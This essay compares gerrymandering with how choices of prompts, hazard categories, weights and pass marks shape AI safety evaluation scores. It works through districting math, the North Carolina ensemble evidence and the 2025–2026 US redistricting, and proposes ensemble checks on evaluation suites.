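# Gerrymandering as a precedent for how AI safety evaluations can be shaped to flatter a model

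## How district lines change election results, and how a safety evaluation becomes a score

Gerrymandering is the drawing of district boundaries to give a party or group more or fewer seats than its votes would otherwise win. The word dates from 1812, when a cartoonist saw a salamander in the outline of a Massachusetts district that Governor Elbridge Gerry had approved. The practice depends on single-member plurality districts, where each district elects the one candidate with the most votes and votes for anyone else win nothing. Most Americans elect their member of the House of Representatives this way, and in most states the legislature redraws the lines after the census, about every ten years. Moving a line changes which votes win nothing, so a party can gain or lose a majority of seats even if every voter votes as before.

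A safety evaluation of an AI model also relies on categories that people choose. Evaluators give the model a set of prompts, many of them requests for help with something harmful. They sort the prompts by type of harm, grade the answers, and combine the grades into a score or a verdict. If the choice of prompts, categories and weights affects a verdict the way district lines affect a seat count, the verdict can change even if the model answers every prompt as before.

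Almost nobody has directly compared gerrymandering with AI safety evaluation. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) borrows the word for audits of how language models treat people who hold several identities at once, which is closer to subgroup fairness than to safety testing. The closest link comes from economics. *The Economics of Partisan Gerrymandering* (Kolotilin and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that dividing voters into districts is mathematically the same problem as a certain kind of persuasion, in which a sender chooses in advance which states of the world to group into one message. An evaluation report is roughly that kind of message, but the result does not cover AI tests, so the comparison remains an analogy, and the way to check it is to work through a small numerical example.

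### Fifty voters in five districts

Bischoff's *Geometry Reveals the Tricks behind Gerrymandering* uses the example of a state with 50 voters, 30 Blue and 20 Red, divided into five districts of ten. Suppose the district lines change but everyone's home and vote stay the same. If the lines follow neighborhoods where everyone agrees, Blue wins three seats and Red wins two, in proportion to their votes. If every district has 6 Blue voters and 4 Red, Blue wins all five seats. If three districts have 6 Red voters and 4 Blue, and the other two have 9 Blue and 1 Red, Red wins three of the five seats with 40% of the vote.

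The map that favors Red uses two techniques on Blue's supporters. Packing concentrates a group's voters in a few districts. Here, Blue wins two seats with 18 votes when 12 would have been enough. Cracking spreads a group's voters thinly over many districts. The other 12 Blue voters are split four to a district, and Blue loses each of those districts. The Brennan Center's *Gerrymandering Explained* (2021) notes that map-makers often combine the two techniques. Blue's six surplus votes and 12 losing votes are called wasted votes, and the efficiency gap uses both parties' wasted votes to measure how much a map favors one of them.

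A map-maker who knows how everyone will vote can win every seat for a party with a majority, but at most a share 2*m* of the seats for a party with a minority share *m* of the vote. In the textbook solution that Kolotilin and Wolitzky start from, the map-maker packs a share 1 − 2*m* of the electorate, all opponents, into districts the party gives up. The remaining 2*m*, half supporters and half opponents, go into districts the party wins with exactly 50% of the vote. Red's 40% could thus approach 80% of the seats in a state with a great many large districts. In the state of 50 voters, Red can win only three of the five seats, because an outright win takes six votes and Red has only 20 voters.

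Real map-makers have to guess how people will vote. Even so, Kolotilin and Wolitzky estimate from precinct returns in the 2016, 2018 and 2020 House elections that ordinary packing and cracking is close to the best a partisan map-maker can do. District lines can leave a party's share of seats far from its share of votes. According to Bischoff's figures, Pennsylvania's Democrats won 51% of the vote in 2012 but only 5 of 18 House seats, while New York's won 58% and 21 of 27.

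All the maps so far have districts of equal size, and American law is strict about this. In *Karcher v. Daggett* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a New Jersey plan whose district populations deviated from equality by less than 1%. Without the rule, Red could win three seats more crudely, with the 30 Blue voters in two districts of 15 and the 20 Red voters in three districts of seven, seven and six. Every district would be unanimous, yet Red would win three to two because each Red vote would count for more than twice as much as a Blue one. Giving equal representation to districts with unequal populations is called malapportionment. Requiring equal populations prevents it but still allows packing and cracking.

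### From a pool of prompts to a pass mark

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that represents a task and lets people compare models. An evaluation suite is a set of such tests whose results an evaluator reports together as evidence about a model. The reported figure depends on a series of decisions, nearly all of which appear in China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since November 2025.

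A safety evaluation begins with a prompt pool, which is all the prompts that an evaluator could include. The standard calls for a pool of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination and breaches of privacy. Assessors then draw at least 1,000 questions at random for people to grade, and at least 1,000 for automatic grading with keywords or classifiers. The model passes if at least 90% of its answers are free of all 31 risks under both methods.

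A model that refused every request would pass that test, so the standard includes another test for over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

Although the test questions are sampled at random, the provider still has discretion over which questions go into the bank. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risk types and at least 20 for each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. The remaining 870 can cover any of these types. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 170 of the 1,130 compulsory questions, a safe rate of 85%, and to none of the other 870. Its safe rate over the whole bank is 91.5%, and it would probably pass. The standard does call for a representative bank, and nothing in it suggests that providers skew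 theirs, but the minimums leave room to do so.

When people choose prompts by hand, their criteria also affect the score. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) includes a guide for grading candidate prompts, which should be realistic, fit their category and distinguish between models. The guide requires any that are too broad or too easy to be rewritten. Excluding easy prompts is sensible, but it will usually make safety scores lower than they would be with those prompts included.

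Hazard categories are the named kinds of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, under which evaluators group and score prompts. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, notes that many laboratories still use their own categories, although a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons has become a common point of reference. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, groups its prompts both by form and by subject. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports both groupings for the same 398 prompts. The three categories by form are direct requests (199 prompts), requests set inside a longer scenario (99), and requests for copyrighted text (100). The seven categories by subject range from 22 prompts on general harm to 100 on copyright.

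Next, a judge, often another language model, decides which answers are unsafe, and its verdicts depend heavily on the cut-off. Stewart and colleagues audited HELM Safety, a public suite of five benchmarks that includes HarmBench. Two language models grade each answer there on a five-point scale, and for the audit an answer passed only if both gave it a perfect mark. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as a successful attack only if the judge gives it 5 out of 5 for compliance with the harmful request. A half-helpful answer would therefore count against the model only under the audit's rule. The title of *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) suggests that judges disagree more in some categories than in others, so changing the judge may also affect some categories'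 scores more than others.

Combining results into one score means choosing how much each category or test counts, even if the evaluator never mentions weights. *RePolicy* (2026) averages six benchmarks equally, whatever their size. *CIBER* (2026), a security benchmark for agents that run code, weights scenarios by their number of test samples. *Gate AI* (2026) reports both kinds of score, because large sources dominate a pooled score, while an equal-weight score counts a tiny source as much as a huge one.

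The remaining choices are the aggregation rule, which turns the many results into one figure or ranking, and the pass mark, the score at which a category or a whole model counts as acceptable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates and only 36 distinguish levels of severity, so a mild lapse and a grave one usually count as one failure each.

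### A hundred prompts in ten categories

Three of these decisions have clear counterparts in elections. Choosing which prompts to include (inclusion) resembles deciding who may vote. Drawing the lines between categories (partition) corresponds to gerrymandering, and setting how much each category counts (weighting) corresponds to malapportionment. The judge loosely resembles the officials who decide which ballots are spoiled, but their decisions concern vote counting and don't involve district lines.

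Grouping the same prompts into different categories can change how many categories a model passes, even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 prompts, the prompts are split into ten categories of ten, and a category passes if at least 90% of its answers are safe. If each category contains two of the unsafe answers, every category scores 80% and none passes. If two categories contain all 20, the other eight score 100% and pass.

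These could be the same 100 answers. Suppose the suite crosses ten subjects with ten styles of request (a plain instruction, role-play, slang, a translation into Tamil and so on), with one prompt for each combination. The model gives unsafe answers only to the role-play and Tamil prompts, whatever the subject. Grouping the answers by subject puts two failures in every category, and no category passes. Grouping them by style puts all 20 failures in two categories and leaves the other eight with none. Each grouping is defensible, and HarmBench's two sets of categories differ in a similar way.

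Unsafe answers can be wasted in the same way as votes. Two are enough to fail a category, so in a category with ten, eight are surplus, like the surplus Blue votes in a 9-to-1 district. A single unsafe answer in an otherwise clean category also has no effect on the count, like a vote for a losing candidate. It takes at least twenty unsafe answers to fail all ten categories, and nineteen can be arranged so that nine categories pass. The comparison is a little uneven, since a party needs about half the votes in a district to win it, while unsafe answers need to make up only a fifth of a category to fail it. Spreading unsafe answers thinly therefore soon stops helping the model, and most of the benefit comes from packing them into a few categories.

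Published results vary enough between categories that merging two of them can hide a failure. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports that 92.7% of harmful prompts in the hate category drew a harmless response, compared with 88.7% for self-harm and 75.1% for sexual content. The paper doesn't set a threshold, but with a pass mark of 90%, hate would pass and the other two would fail. By the paper's counts, a merged hate and self-harm category would have 36 harmful responses to 435 harmful prompts (assuming no prompt carries both labels), or 91.7% harmless. The merged category would pass, and the self-harm failure would no longer be visible.

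Redrawing categories cannot change a plain average over prompts. If category *c* has *n<sub>c</sub>* prompts and a share *r<sub>c</sub>* of safe answers, the average is Σ*n<sub>c</sub>r<sub>c</sub>* / Σ*n<sub>c</sub>*. The numerator is the number of safe answers and the denominator is the number of prompts, so the category lines drop out. Similarly, nobody can gerrymander a governor's race, because officials add up the votes of the whole state. Partition therefore matters only where categories have pass marks, weights or separate reporting. The Chinese standard applies its 90% mark to all the sampled answers together and sets no mark by category, so relabeling the questions in a finished bank could not change the verdict. In HELM Safety, the two groupings of HarmBench don't affect the HarmBench score, but the boundary between HarmBench and the other four tests affects the headline figure,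 which is a mean over tests.

Scrapping the categories would be a poor remedy, however, because they show where a model fails, which is also why it matters who draws them. A model that is slightly unreliable in every category and one that helps with every request about self-harm and fraud can both average 80%. Stewart and colleagues criticize composite safety scores in general for this reason. Two models with the same total can differ sharply on a particular behavior, and many safety decisions concern that behavior.

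Changing the category weights changes the total score directly. In the version with two failed categories and eight clean ones, equal weights of 10% give a score of 80%. If the two failed categories count for 5% each and the clean ones share the other 90%, the score rises to 90%, exactly the pass mark.

The electoral comparison seems weakest on how prompts are weighted. Unequal districts are wrong because voters are entitled to an equal say, which isn't true of prompts. There is a good case for counting help with a chemical weapon more heavily than help with spam. Yu and colleagues point out that raw refusal rates treat all harms as equally common, even though some are requested orders of magnitude more often than others. Equal weights therefore need to be justified as much as unequal ones do, and the useful question is whether anyone gave a reason for the weights chosen.

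Many weights reflect only what was easy to collect. The seven hazard categories in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) range from 1,810 to 27,250 prompts. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, pooled ten earlier datasets and found more than three times as many tests about fraud as about self-harm. Their own benchmark has 44 categories of exactly ten prompts. This gives each category equal weight, much as equal populations do for districts, but the result can still depend on where the lines are drawn. The swing from no passes to eight occurred with categories of exactly ten.

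Inclusion is the most powerful of the three levers because it changes even the plain average. If the two failed categories are left out, the model is safe on 80 prompts out of 80. Similarly, if 11 Blue voters are struck from the roll, Red wins the statewide vote 20 to 19. Adding easy material also raises the average, but less sharply. Under the strict cut-off in Stewart and colleagues' audit, the models in HELM Safety pass 67% of HarmBench but between 92% and 94% of three other tests of harmful requests that nearly every model now passes, so the mean of the four is about 87%.

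Changing the mix of topics in a test does not always change the score. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) reduced the share of over-represented topics in benchmarks that mostly measure ability rather than safety. Accuracy changed substantially on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, but hardly at all on BoolQ, a reading test. The size of the effect depends on how unevenly the model performs across topics.

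An election also has a register of voters, so anyone can check who is missing, but a prompt pool has no complete list to check against because people can always write more prompts. The nearest substitute is a statement of what the evaluator left out, and only 34% of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review specify the risks they do not cover. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a report on a content-safety model, discloses that one of its averages omits the category for spam and flooding because the labels there are much more ambiguous than elsewhere.

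The comparison between maps and evaluations is about effects, and intent needs separate evidence. Florida's voters split almost evenly in the 2000 presidential election, yet Republicans came out ahead in 68% of the state's congressional districts. When researchers had a nonpartisan algorithm draw compact districts instead, the results still leaned Republican, as Bischoff recounts, because so many Democrats live in cities and end up packed into fewer districts. The shortage of self-harm prompts in the older datasets looks similar. It would have raised any pooled score for a model that was weak on self-harm, even if nobody planned it.

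A district's shape is also a poor guide to motive. The Brennan Center warns that tidy districts can conceal a careful gerrymander, and that a ragged one may just follow a river. For evaluations, the order of events is probably a better guide. A map-maker has to predict votes, whereas an evaluator can run the entire prompt pool before choosing the categories. Perfect knowledge of the results, which is a simplifying assumption in the theory of gerrymandering, is therefore quite possible in testing. Fixing the categories and weights before the run removes most of that advantage, though a developer may still know where the previous version of the model was weak.

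## North Carolina's congressional map: measuring bias against thousands of neutral maps

The legislators behind North Carolina's 2016 congressional map openly stated their partisan intent, which is usually hard to prove. Under the previous map, Republicans had won 9 of the state's 13 House seats in 2012 with 49% of the vote, and 10 in 2014 with 55%. A federal court then struck down two of the districts as racial gerrymanders, so the Republican legislature had to draw a new map. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) describe what followed. David Lewis and Robert Rucho, who chaired the redistricting committee, told their consultant, Thomas Hofeller, to preserve the party's ten-to-three advantage. Hofeller drew the lines using precinct-level results from past elections. The committee approved a list of his criteria only afterwards, and one of them was labeled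 "Partisan Advantage".

Lewis told fellow legislators that he was aiming for ten seats because he didn't believe a map with eleven was possible. He also said, "I think electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats." Republicans won 10 of the 13 seats in 2016 with 53% of the vote. Two years later they won 9 of 12 with 50%, and the thirteenth seat was still empty in mid-2019 because fraud had tainted the election for it.

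The state's Democratic Party, the nonprofit Common Cause and 14 voters sued in 2016, and a three-judge federal court twice ruled the map unconstitutional. The Supreme Court took the case together with one from Maryland, where Democrats had gerrymandered the map. Officials there needed to remove about 10,000 people from one district to equalize populations. They moved 360,000 out and 350,000 others in, and a safe Republican seat became a Democratic one. In June 2019 the Court ruled 5–4 that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering.

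Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that both maps were highly partisan. But he thought the Constitution lets legislators seek some partisan advantage, so a court would have to know what a fair map looks like and how far a real one may depart from it. A fair map might have many competitive districts, or give each party safe seats in proportion to its support, or follow traditional criteria such as compactness. These aims conflict. If every district were competitive, for instance, a party with a narrow statewide lead could win nearly all of them. Roberts thought politicians should choose between these aims, and that even if judges chose one, they would have no principled way to answer "How much is too much?"

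By then researchers had offered courts two ways to measure a gerrymander. One gives a map a single score, and the other compares it with thousands of alternatives.

### The efficiency gap

The law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos and the political scientist Eric McGhee devised the efficiency gap, which is the difference between two parties' wasted votes, divided by all votes cast. A winner's wasted votes are those beyond half the district's total.

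In the map that favors Red in the state of 50 voters, Blue loses three districts with 4 votes in each, which wastes 12. It wins the other two with 9 votes in each, 4 more than half, which wastes another 8, for a total of 20. (The earlier count was 18 because it measured Blue's surplus above six votes, an outright majority, instead of above half.) Red wastes one vote in each of its three wins and one in each of its two losses, or 5 in all. The gap is (20 − 5)/50, or 30% in Red's favor.

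The same calculation works for the other possible results in that state:

| Seats won (Blue–Red) | Blue's wasted votes | Red's wasted votes | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5 | 20 | 30% in Blue's favor |
| 4–1 | 10 | 15 | 10% in Blue's favor |
| 3–2 | 15 | 10 | 10% in Red's favor |
| 2–3 | 20 | 5 | 30% in Red's favor |

The table needs no district details because, for a given vote share, the gap depends only on how many seats each party wins. *A formula goes to court* (Bernstein and Duchin, 2017) shows that if every district has the same turnout, winning any seat cuts a party's wasted votes by half a district's turnout. The gap against a party then simplifies to 2*V* − *S* − ½, where *V* is the party's share of the vote and *S* its share of the seats, so packing and cracking affect the gap only if they change the number of seats won. For Blue in the map that favors Red, the gap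 is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5, or 0.3.

The formula also sets an odd standard for the right result. The gap is zero when *S* = 2*V* − ½, so a party with 60% of the vote should have 70% of the seats, or three and a half seats in a state with five districts. Every possible map of the 50-voter state therefore has a gap of at least 10%, even the map that gives each party seats in exact proportion to its votes. That is above the 8% that Stephanopoulos and McGhee proposed as a warning level. They did confine their historical analysis to elections with at least eight seats, but when Bernstein and Duchin wrote, 21 states had four or fewer congressional districts.

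Close races also make the efficiency gap unstable, because a late swing that tips several of them the same way can make a map that looked fair look like a gerrymander. A count of hazard categories passed would be similarly unstable if several categories sat close to the pass mark. Under the efficiency gap, a district counts as perfectly neutral only when one side wins it by 75% to 25%, and once a party has more than about 79% of the statewide vote, every possible map exceeds the warning level. *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering* (2017) shows that in some cases only bizarrely shaped districts can make the gap small.

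The efficiency gap reached the Supreme Court in *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), a case from Wisconsin. Republicans there drew new state assembly districts in 2011 and won 60 of the 99 seats the next year with 48.6% of the vote. A federal court struck the map down in 2016. The efficiency gaps, between 10% and 13%, were central evidence, but because the measure is crude, the court sensibly treated them as corroboration and also required proof of intent.

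The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the measure was valid. It held that voters who claim their votes were diluted must show that they live in a packed or cracked district, which a statewide score cannot show. Ellenberg (2020), in *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy*, similarly points out that half the votes in every district count as wasted, whether or not the district is gerrymandered, so the gap doesn't show which districts a map-maker has manipulated.

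### Drawing thousands of maps without regard to party

Ellenberg argues that a suspect map should be compared with the maps a state might have adopted if nobody had been trying to help a party. The political scientists Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden popularized this approach in 2013 by having a computer draw many district maps that ignored party and race. A collection of maps generated under stated neutral rules is called an ensemble.

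The first step is to write the rules in a form a computer can check. Districts must have nearly equal populations and be in one piece. Most states also call for reasonably compact districts, many discourage splitting counties, and federal law protects the ability of minority voters to elect candidates they prefer. The computer represents the state as a network of precincts, linking any two that share a border, and a map assigns every precinct to a district.

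Nobody can list all the maps. Wisconsin has 6,672 voting wards and 99 assembly districts, so there are 99<sup>6672</sup> ways to assign wards to districts before any rule applies. Researchers instead take a random walk from one valid map to another. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2019), in *Recombination*, describe a walk in which each step redraws two districts:

1. Pick two neighboring districts and merge them.
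2. Draw a random tree through the merged area, meaning a set of links that joins all its precincts with exactly one route between any two.
3. Find a link whose removal would leave two pieces with nearly equal populations, and cut it. If there is no such link, draw another tree.
4. Make the two pieces the new districts, and start again with another pair.

Cutting one link of a tree always leaves two connected pieces, so both new districts are contiguous. They also tend to be compact. An older kind of walk, which moves one precinct at a time across a boundary, is very slow to move away from its starting point. On a test grid of 10,000 cells, DeFord and colleagues could still see the original districts after a million such moves. Recombination gives stable results within tens of thousands of steps, which take a few hours to a few days on a laptop.

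Once the ensemble is ready, researchers take the votes from a past election and count them again under every map. This gives a distribution of results, such as the share of maps in which Democrats win three seats, four seats, and so on. Researchers then check where the real map falls in that distribution. If it lies far in a tail, the neutral rules and the state's geography are unlikely to explain it.

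### Where the North Carolina map fell

For *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina*, Herschlag, Kang and colleagues (2018) took their rules from a redistricting bill that passed the state's House in 2015. The rules called for equal populations, connected and compact districts, few split counties, and two districts with enough Black voters to affect the winner. The researchers generated about 24,000 maps using a random walk that moved single precincts between districts rather than recombining whole districts. They restarted the walk for each map so that the results would not depend on one starting point.

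With either the 2012 or the 2016 votes, fewer than 1% of those maps gave the same party split as the legislature's 2016 map. A bipartisan panel of retired judges had also drawn a map for a project at Duke University. Its party split matched that of 39% of the ensemble with the 2012 votes and 28% with the 2016 votes.

Unlike the efficiency gap, the ensemble also showed which districts were packed and cracked. Herschlag and colleagues ranked the 13 districts of each map from most Republican to most Democratic. In the legislature's 2016 map, the three most Democratic districts held many more Democrats than their counterparts in the ensemble (packing), and the districts in the middle of the ranking held fewer (cracking). The researchers then examined about 2,500 maps that differed only slightly from the 2016 map. Nearly any small change to the boundaries made that map less partisan, whereas similar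 changes to the judges' map made little difference, so the legislature's map had probably been carefully tuned.

The federal court that heard the North Carolina case relied on two ensembles of maps. As Justice Elena Kagan recounted in her U.S. Supreme Court dissent, one expert generated 3,000 maps using the same election data as Hofeller and all of the redistricting committee's criteria except partisan advantage. Every one would have given Democrats at least one more seat than the real map, and 77% would have given them three or four more. Another expert produced 24,518 maps using more general criteria, and more than 99% of those would have given Democrats at least one more seat.

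Kagan thought this evidence answered both of Roberts's questions. The lower courts had not needed a theory of fairness, because they compared the map with what North Carolina would probably have drawn under its own rules if its politicians had not been seeking partisan gain. And a map more skewed than all 3,000 alternatives was, in her view, too skewed by any sensible standard.

Roberts replied that the baseline would then depend on "criteria offered by the gerrymanderers themselves". Different criteria would shift the middle of the distribution, so the same map could be lawful or unlawful depending on what the mapmakers said they wanted. He also saw no way to choose a cut-off, whether 25% or 75% from the median map.

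Kagan's argument is more persuasive in North Carolina's case. Two ensembles with different rules gave almost the same result, so the choice of rules did not determine it. Roberts's objection is stronger for a map that is moderately unusual under one set of rules and ordinary under another, and a court would need some convention for those cases. But the courts could have been cautious about moderate outliers and still rejected extreme ones.

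State courts have used the method. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court relied heavily on it when it threw out the state's congressional map in 2018. The next year, as *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021) recounts, a North Carolina court unanimously struck down the state's legislative maps in a ruling that Ellenberg describes as deeply rooted in ensemble evidence. More recently, *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) compares New Hampshire's State Senate and Executive Council districts with millions of alternatives, an analysis that nobody had presented when opponents challenged those districts in court. In federal courts, however, *Rucho* barred claims of partisan gerrymandering, and Roberts pointed reformers toward state law and independent commissions instead. The ruling removed one obstacle to the redrawing of House districts in 2025 and 2026.

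### Bias that nobody drew

Chen and Rodden asked how much of the Republican advantage in American elections came from deliberate gerrymandering and how much from where people live. They found that geography alone can produce a substantial bias, an effect known as unintentional gerrymandering. The Republican lean of Florida's computer-drawn districts, described earlier, is an example.

In Wisconsin, an ensemble of maps made it possible to separate the effect of geography from the effect of the district lines. Ellenberg describes a 2017 study by Herschlag, Ravier and Mattingly, who counted the votes of the 2012 assembly election under 19,184 alternative maps. The parties were nearly level in votes, so proportionality would suggest about 50 Republican seats out of 99. The most common result in the ensemble was 55, and the real map produced 60. About half of the ten or so extra seats therefore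 came from geography and half from the lines the legislature chose, whereas a proportional baseline would have attributed all of them to the lines.

Geography can also make a proportional result suspicious. Republicans win about 35% of the vote in statewide elections in Massachusetts, but they are spread so evenly that ordinary compact districts consistently elect only Democrats. A map that gave Republicans a third of the House seats there would be an extreme outlier, and drawing it would take deliberate effort. Roberts wrote that gerrymandering claims always rest on a desire for proportional representation. Ellenberg, who joined a brief by mathematicians in the case, calls this "wildly off the mark", since a proportional map can be an outlier in one state's ensemble and typical in another's.

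A published safety score needs a similar baseline, made up of the scores the same model would have received on other suites the evaluator could reasonably have chosen. A high score isn't evidence of a skewed suite, because the model may be safe on nearly everything, and there is no reason to expect two rival models to score the same.

### Random suites from a declared pool

Redrawing district lines moves voters between districts without removing any, so a literal copy of the method would keep every prompt and vary only the categories. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with 20 unsafe answers, no categories passed under one grouping and eight passed under another. If a computer sorts the prompts at random into ten categories of ten, an average of about 3.6 categories pass. This is a poor baseline because ten prompts picked at random don't form a meaningful category. A computer-drawn district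 is recognizable as a district as long as it is in one piece, but there is no equally simple rule for a hazard category. There may be only a handful of sensible ways to divide a given set of prompts, and an evaluator could report the result under each.

Ensembles are better suited to checking which tests go into a suite. Suppose an evaluator declares a pool of 40 tests, states that a suite will contain 8 of them, and runs the model on all 40. There are 76,904,685 possible suites. Tests have no borders, so a computer can draw suites directly instead of using a random walk, or even go through every one.

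Suppose the model passes 24 of the 40 tests, and the published suite contains 8 of those 24. An average suite of 8 tests would contain 4.8 passes. Only 735,471 of the possible suites, or 0.96%, contain only passes, so the published one is roughly as unusual as North Carolina's ten-to-three split. A suite with 7 passes would be much less unusual, since about 8% of suites have at least that many. The evaluator could report where the published suite ranks among the possible suites next to the score, so readers would know whether the choice of tests had helped the model.

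The check on nearby maps also applies to test suites. Replacing one test in the suite with one from outside it gives 8 × 32, or 256, neighboring suites. If the tests produce graded scores, about half of those swaps should raise the average of a typical suite. If almost all the swaps lower it, the suite is near a peak, like the 2016 map.

The selection rules affect the answer, as Roberts warned. For example, the 40 tests might fall into four hazard categories of ten, with every suite required to include two from each. If a model passes 24 tests, split 10, 8, 4 and 2 across the categories, it passes every test in only 0.18% of the permitted suites. If the 24 passes are split evenly, the figure is 1.2%. An evaluator should therefore declare the rules before seeing any results, then check whether the conclusion holds under other rules.

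An unusual position would not prove cherry-picking, because the missing tests may have been broken, out of date or irrelevant to the model's intended use. In gerrymandering cases, the lower courts allowed for such explanations by letting the state offer a legitimate reason for its map after the plaintiffs had proved intent and effect. For evaluations, it would be reasonable to skip the question of intent and ask for the reason as soon as the effect is clear.

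An ensemble takes more work to build for AI evaluations than for congressional maps. The votes already exist, and counting them again under another map takes little effort. Test results exist only if someone runs the tests, so checking a suite of 8 this way would require five times as much testing. Only the developer can test an unreleased model, unless it gives outsiders access.

### A pool without a census

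The main objection to applying this method to AI evaluations is that map-makers have to work with a population they did not choose. The census counts the residents, the law requires districts to include all of them, and past elections record how they voted. There is no comparable count for a prompt pool, and no law or general agreement determines what belongs in it. If the evaluator chooses the pool as well as the suite, the bias can move from the suite to the pool.

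It would be easy to do. Suppose the evaluator in the example adds 20 tests to the pool, all of which the model passes. The model now passes 44 out of 60, and the share of possible suites in which it passes every test rises from 0.96% to 6.9%. The published suite and the model's answers haven't changed, but the suite is now a fairly ordinary choice rather than an extreme outlier. Nobody in North Carolina could have added 20 friendly precincts to the state, so Roberts's complaint about criteria that come from the gerrymanderers is considerably stronger against test suites than it was against maps.

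The lack of agreed rules is the less serious part of the objection, because redistricting rules are also less settled than the contrast suggests. DeFord and colleagues note that redistricting laws are "never precise enough to admit a single unambiguous mathematical interpretation". Most states require compact districts, for example, but very few define compactness. Herschlag and colleagues concede that there is no correct probability distribution over maps, and that somebody has to decide whether a very compact map should count for more than a barely acceptable one. They varied these choices and reran the analysis, and the results hardly changed. Evaluators could likewise repeat their comparison with several pools and several sets of rules. If a suite is in the most flattering 1% every time, the result can't be blamed on the details of any one pool.

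Trying several pools does not help, however, if they all have the same gap. For instance, suites drawn at random from the older datasets that Xie and colleagues combined would usually have too few self-harm tests, as the datasets do. A published suite with the same shortage would look typical, even if it flattered a model that handles self-harm badly. An ensemble cannot detect this counterpart of unintentional gerrymandering because the baseline has the same bias.

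Courts can accept that kind of bias in a map because people choose where to live, and American elections are organized by place. There is no similar reason to accept an unbalanced prompt pool, because anyone can correct it by writing more prompts. An ordinary position in the ensemble therefore supports only the conclusion that the selection from this pool did not favor the model. People who know about the harms that matter still have to examine the pool to judge whether it covers them.

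Who compiles the pool, and when, therefore matters more than how the suites are drawn from it. If someone other than the developer fixes the pool before the model is tested, the developer at least cannot add tests the model is known to pass. The 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed could serve as a rough first pool, although developers can train their models on public tests.

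## The 2025–2026 redrawing of US districts and the November 2026 result

Parties draw maps to win future elections, but ensemble tests use votes from past ones. In November 2026, nine states elected House members in districts redrawn since 2024, outside the usual ten-year cycle. Republicans had drawn most of the new lines with Donald Trump's 2024 support in mind. Many voters then switched sides, and Democrats won most of the seats that Republicans had designed for themselves.

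### From Texas to nine new maps

In July 2025 President Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw the state's House districts. Democratic legislators walked out for more than two weeks to delay the vote (Michigan Public, 2025), but in August the governor signed a map that could give Republicans five more seats than the 25 of 38 they held. California's Democrats responded with a map designed to win them five more seats. Voters approved it in November, replacing the map that the state's independent commission had drawn.

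Missouri, North Carolina and Ohio adopted maps that favored Republicans in the autumn of 2025. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) notes that Ohio's constitution required the state to redraw its map. After a successful challenge to Utah's old map, a judge imposed a new one with a Democratic-leaning seat. Florida's Republicans drew a map intended to win them four more seats.

*Rucho* had already barred federal courts from hearing claims of partisan gerrymandering. In April 2026 the Supreme Court also weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection for districts with large minority populations, in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee then each adopted a map designed to add one Republican seat. Researchers usually include the Act's protection among an ensemble's neutral rules, so the ruling may also change which maps count as neutral.

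According to an Associated Press account in ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois refused to take up redistricting, and new maps failed in the state senates of Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland. Virginia's Supreme Court threw out a map that could have given Democrats up to four seats. Missouri used its new map in the August primary, but the state's highest court ruled that voters had to approve it before the state used it again. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that position in late September, so Missouri went back to its old map.

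The redrawing left nine states with new districts and about one in ten of the country's potential voters in a different district from 2024. By the Associated Press count in ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026), Republicans targeted 15 seats and Democrats six, so Republicans would gain up to nine seats overall if every map performed as designed.

### What happened in November

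Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats, their highest total since 2008 (Rakich 2026, *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*). Two days after the election, *Who won the redistricting war?* (Oppenheim 2026) listed the results in the targeted seats, with one race in Florida and one in Louisiana still undecided. Democrats held the Florida seat, and the Louisiana race went to a runoff.

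| State | Party the map favored | Seats it targeted | Targets it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republican | 5 | 1 |
| Florida | Republican | 4 | 0 |
| Ohio | Republican | 2 | 0 |
| Alabama | Republican | 1 | 0 |
| North Carolina | Republican | 1 | 0 |
| Tennessee | Republican | 1 | 1 |
| Louisiana | Republican | 1 | Runoff |
| California | Democratic | 5 | 5 |
| Utah | Democratic | 1 | 1 |

Republicans also lost seats they already held. They lost two in Texas, according to *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026). In North Carolina, where they had held 10 of 14 seats, they lost at least six.

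### The arithmetic of a dummymander

A gerrymander that loses seats for its own party is called a dummymander. This can happen because a party has a limited number of supporters and has to spread them more thinly to win more districts, which leaves a smaller margin in each.

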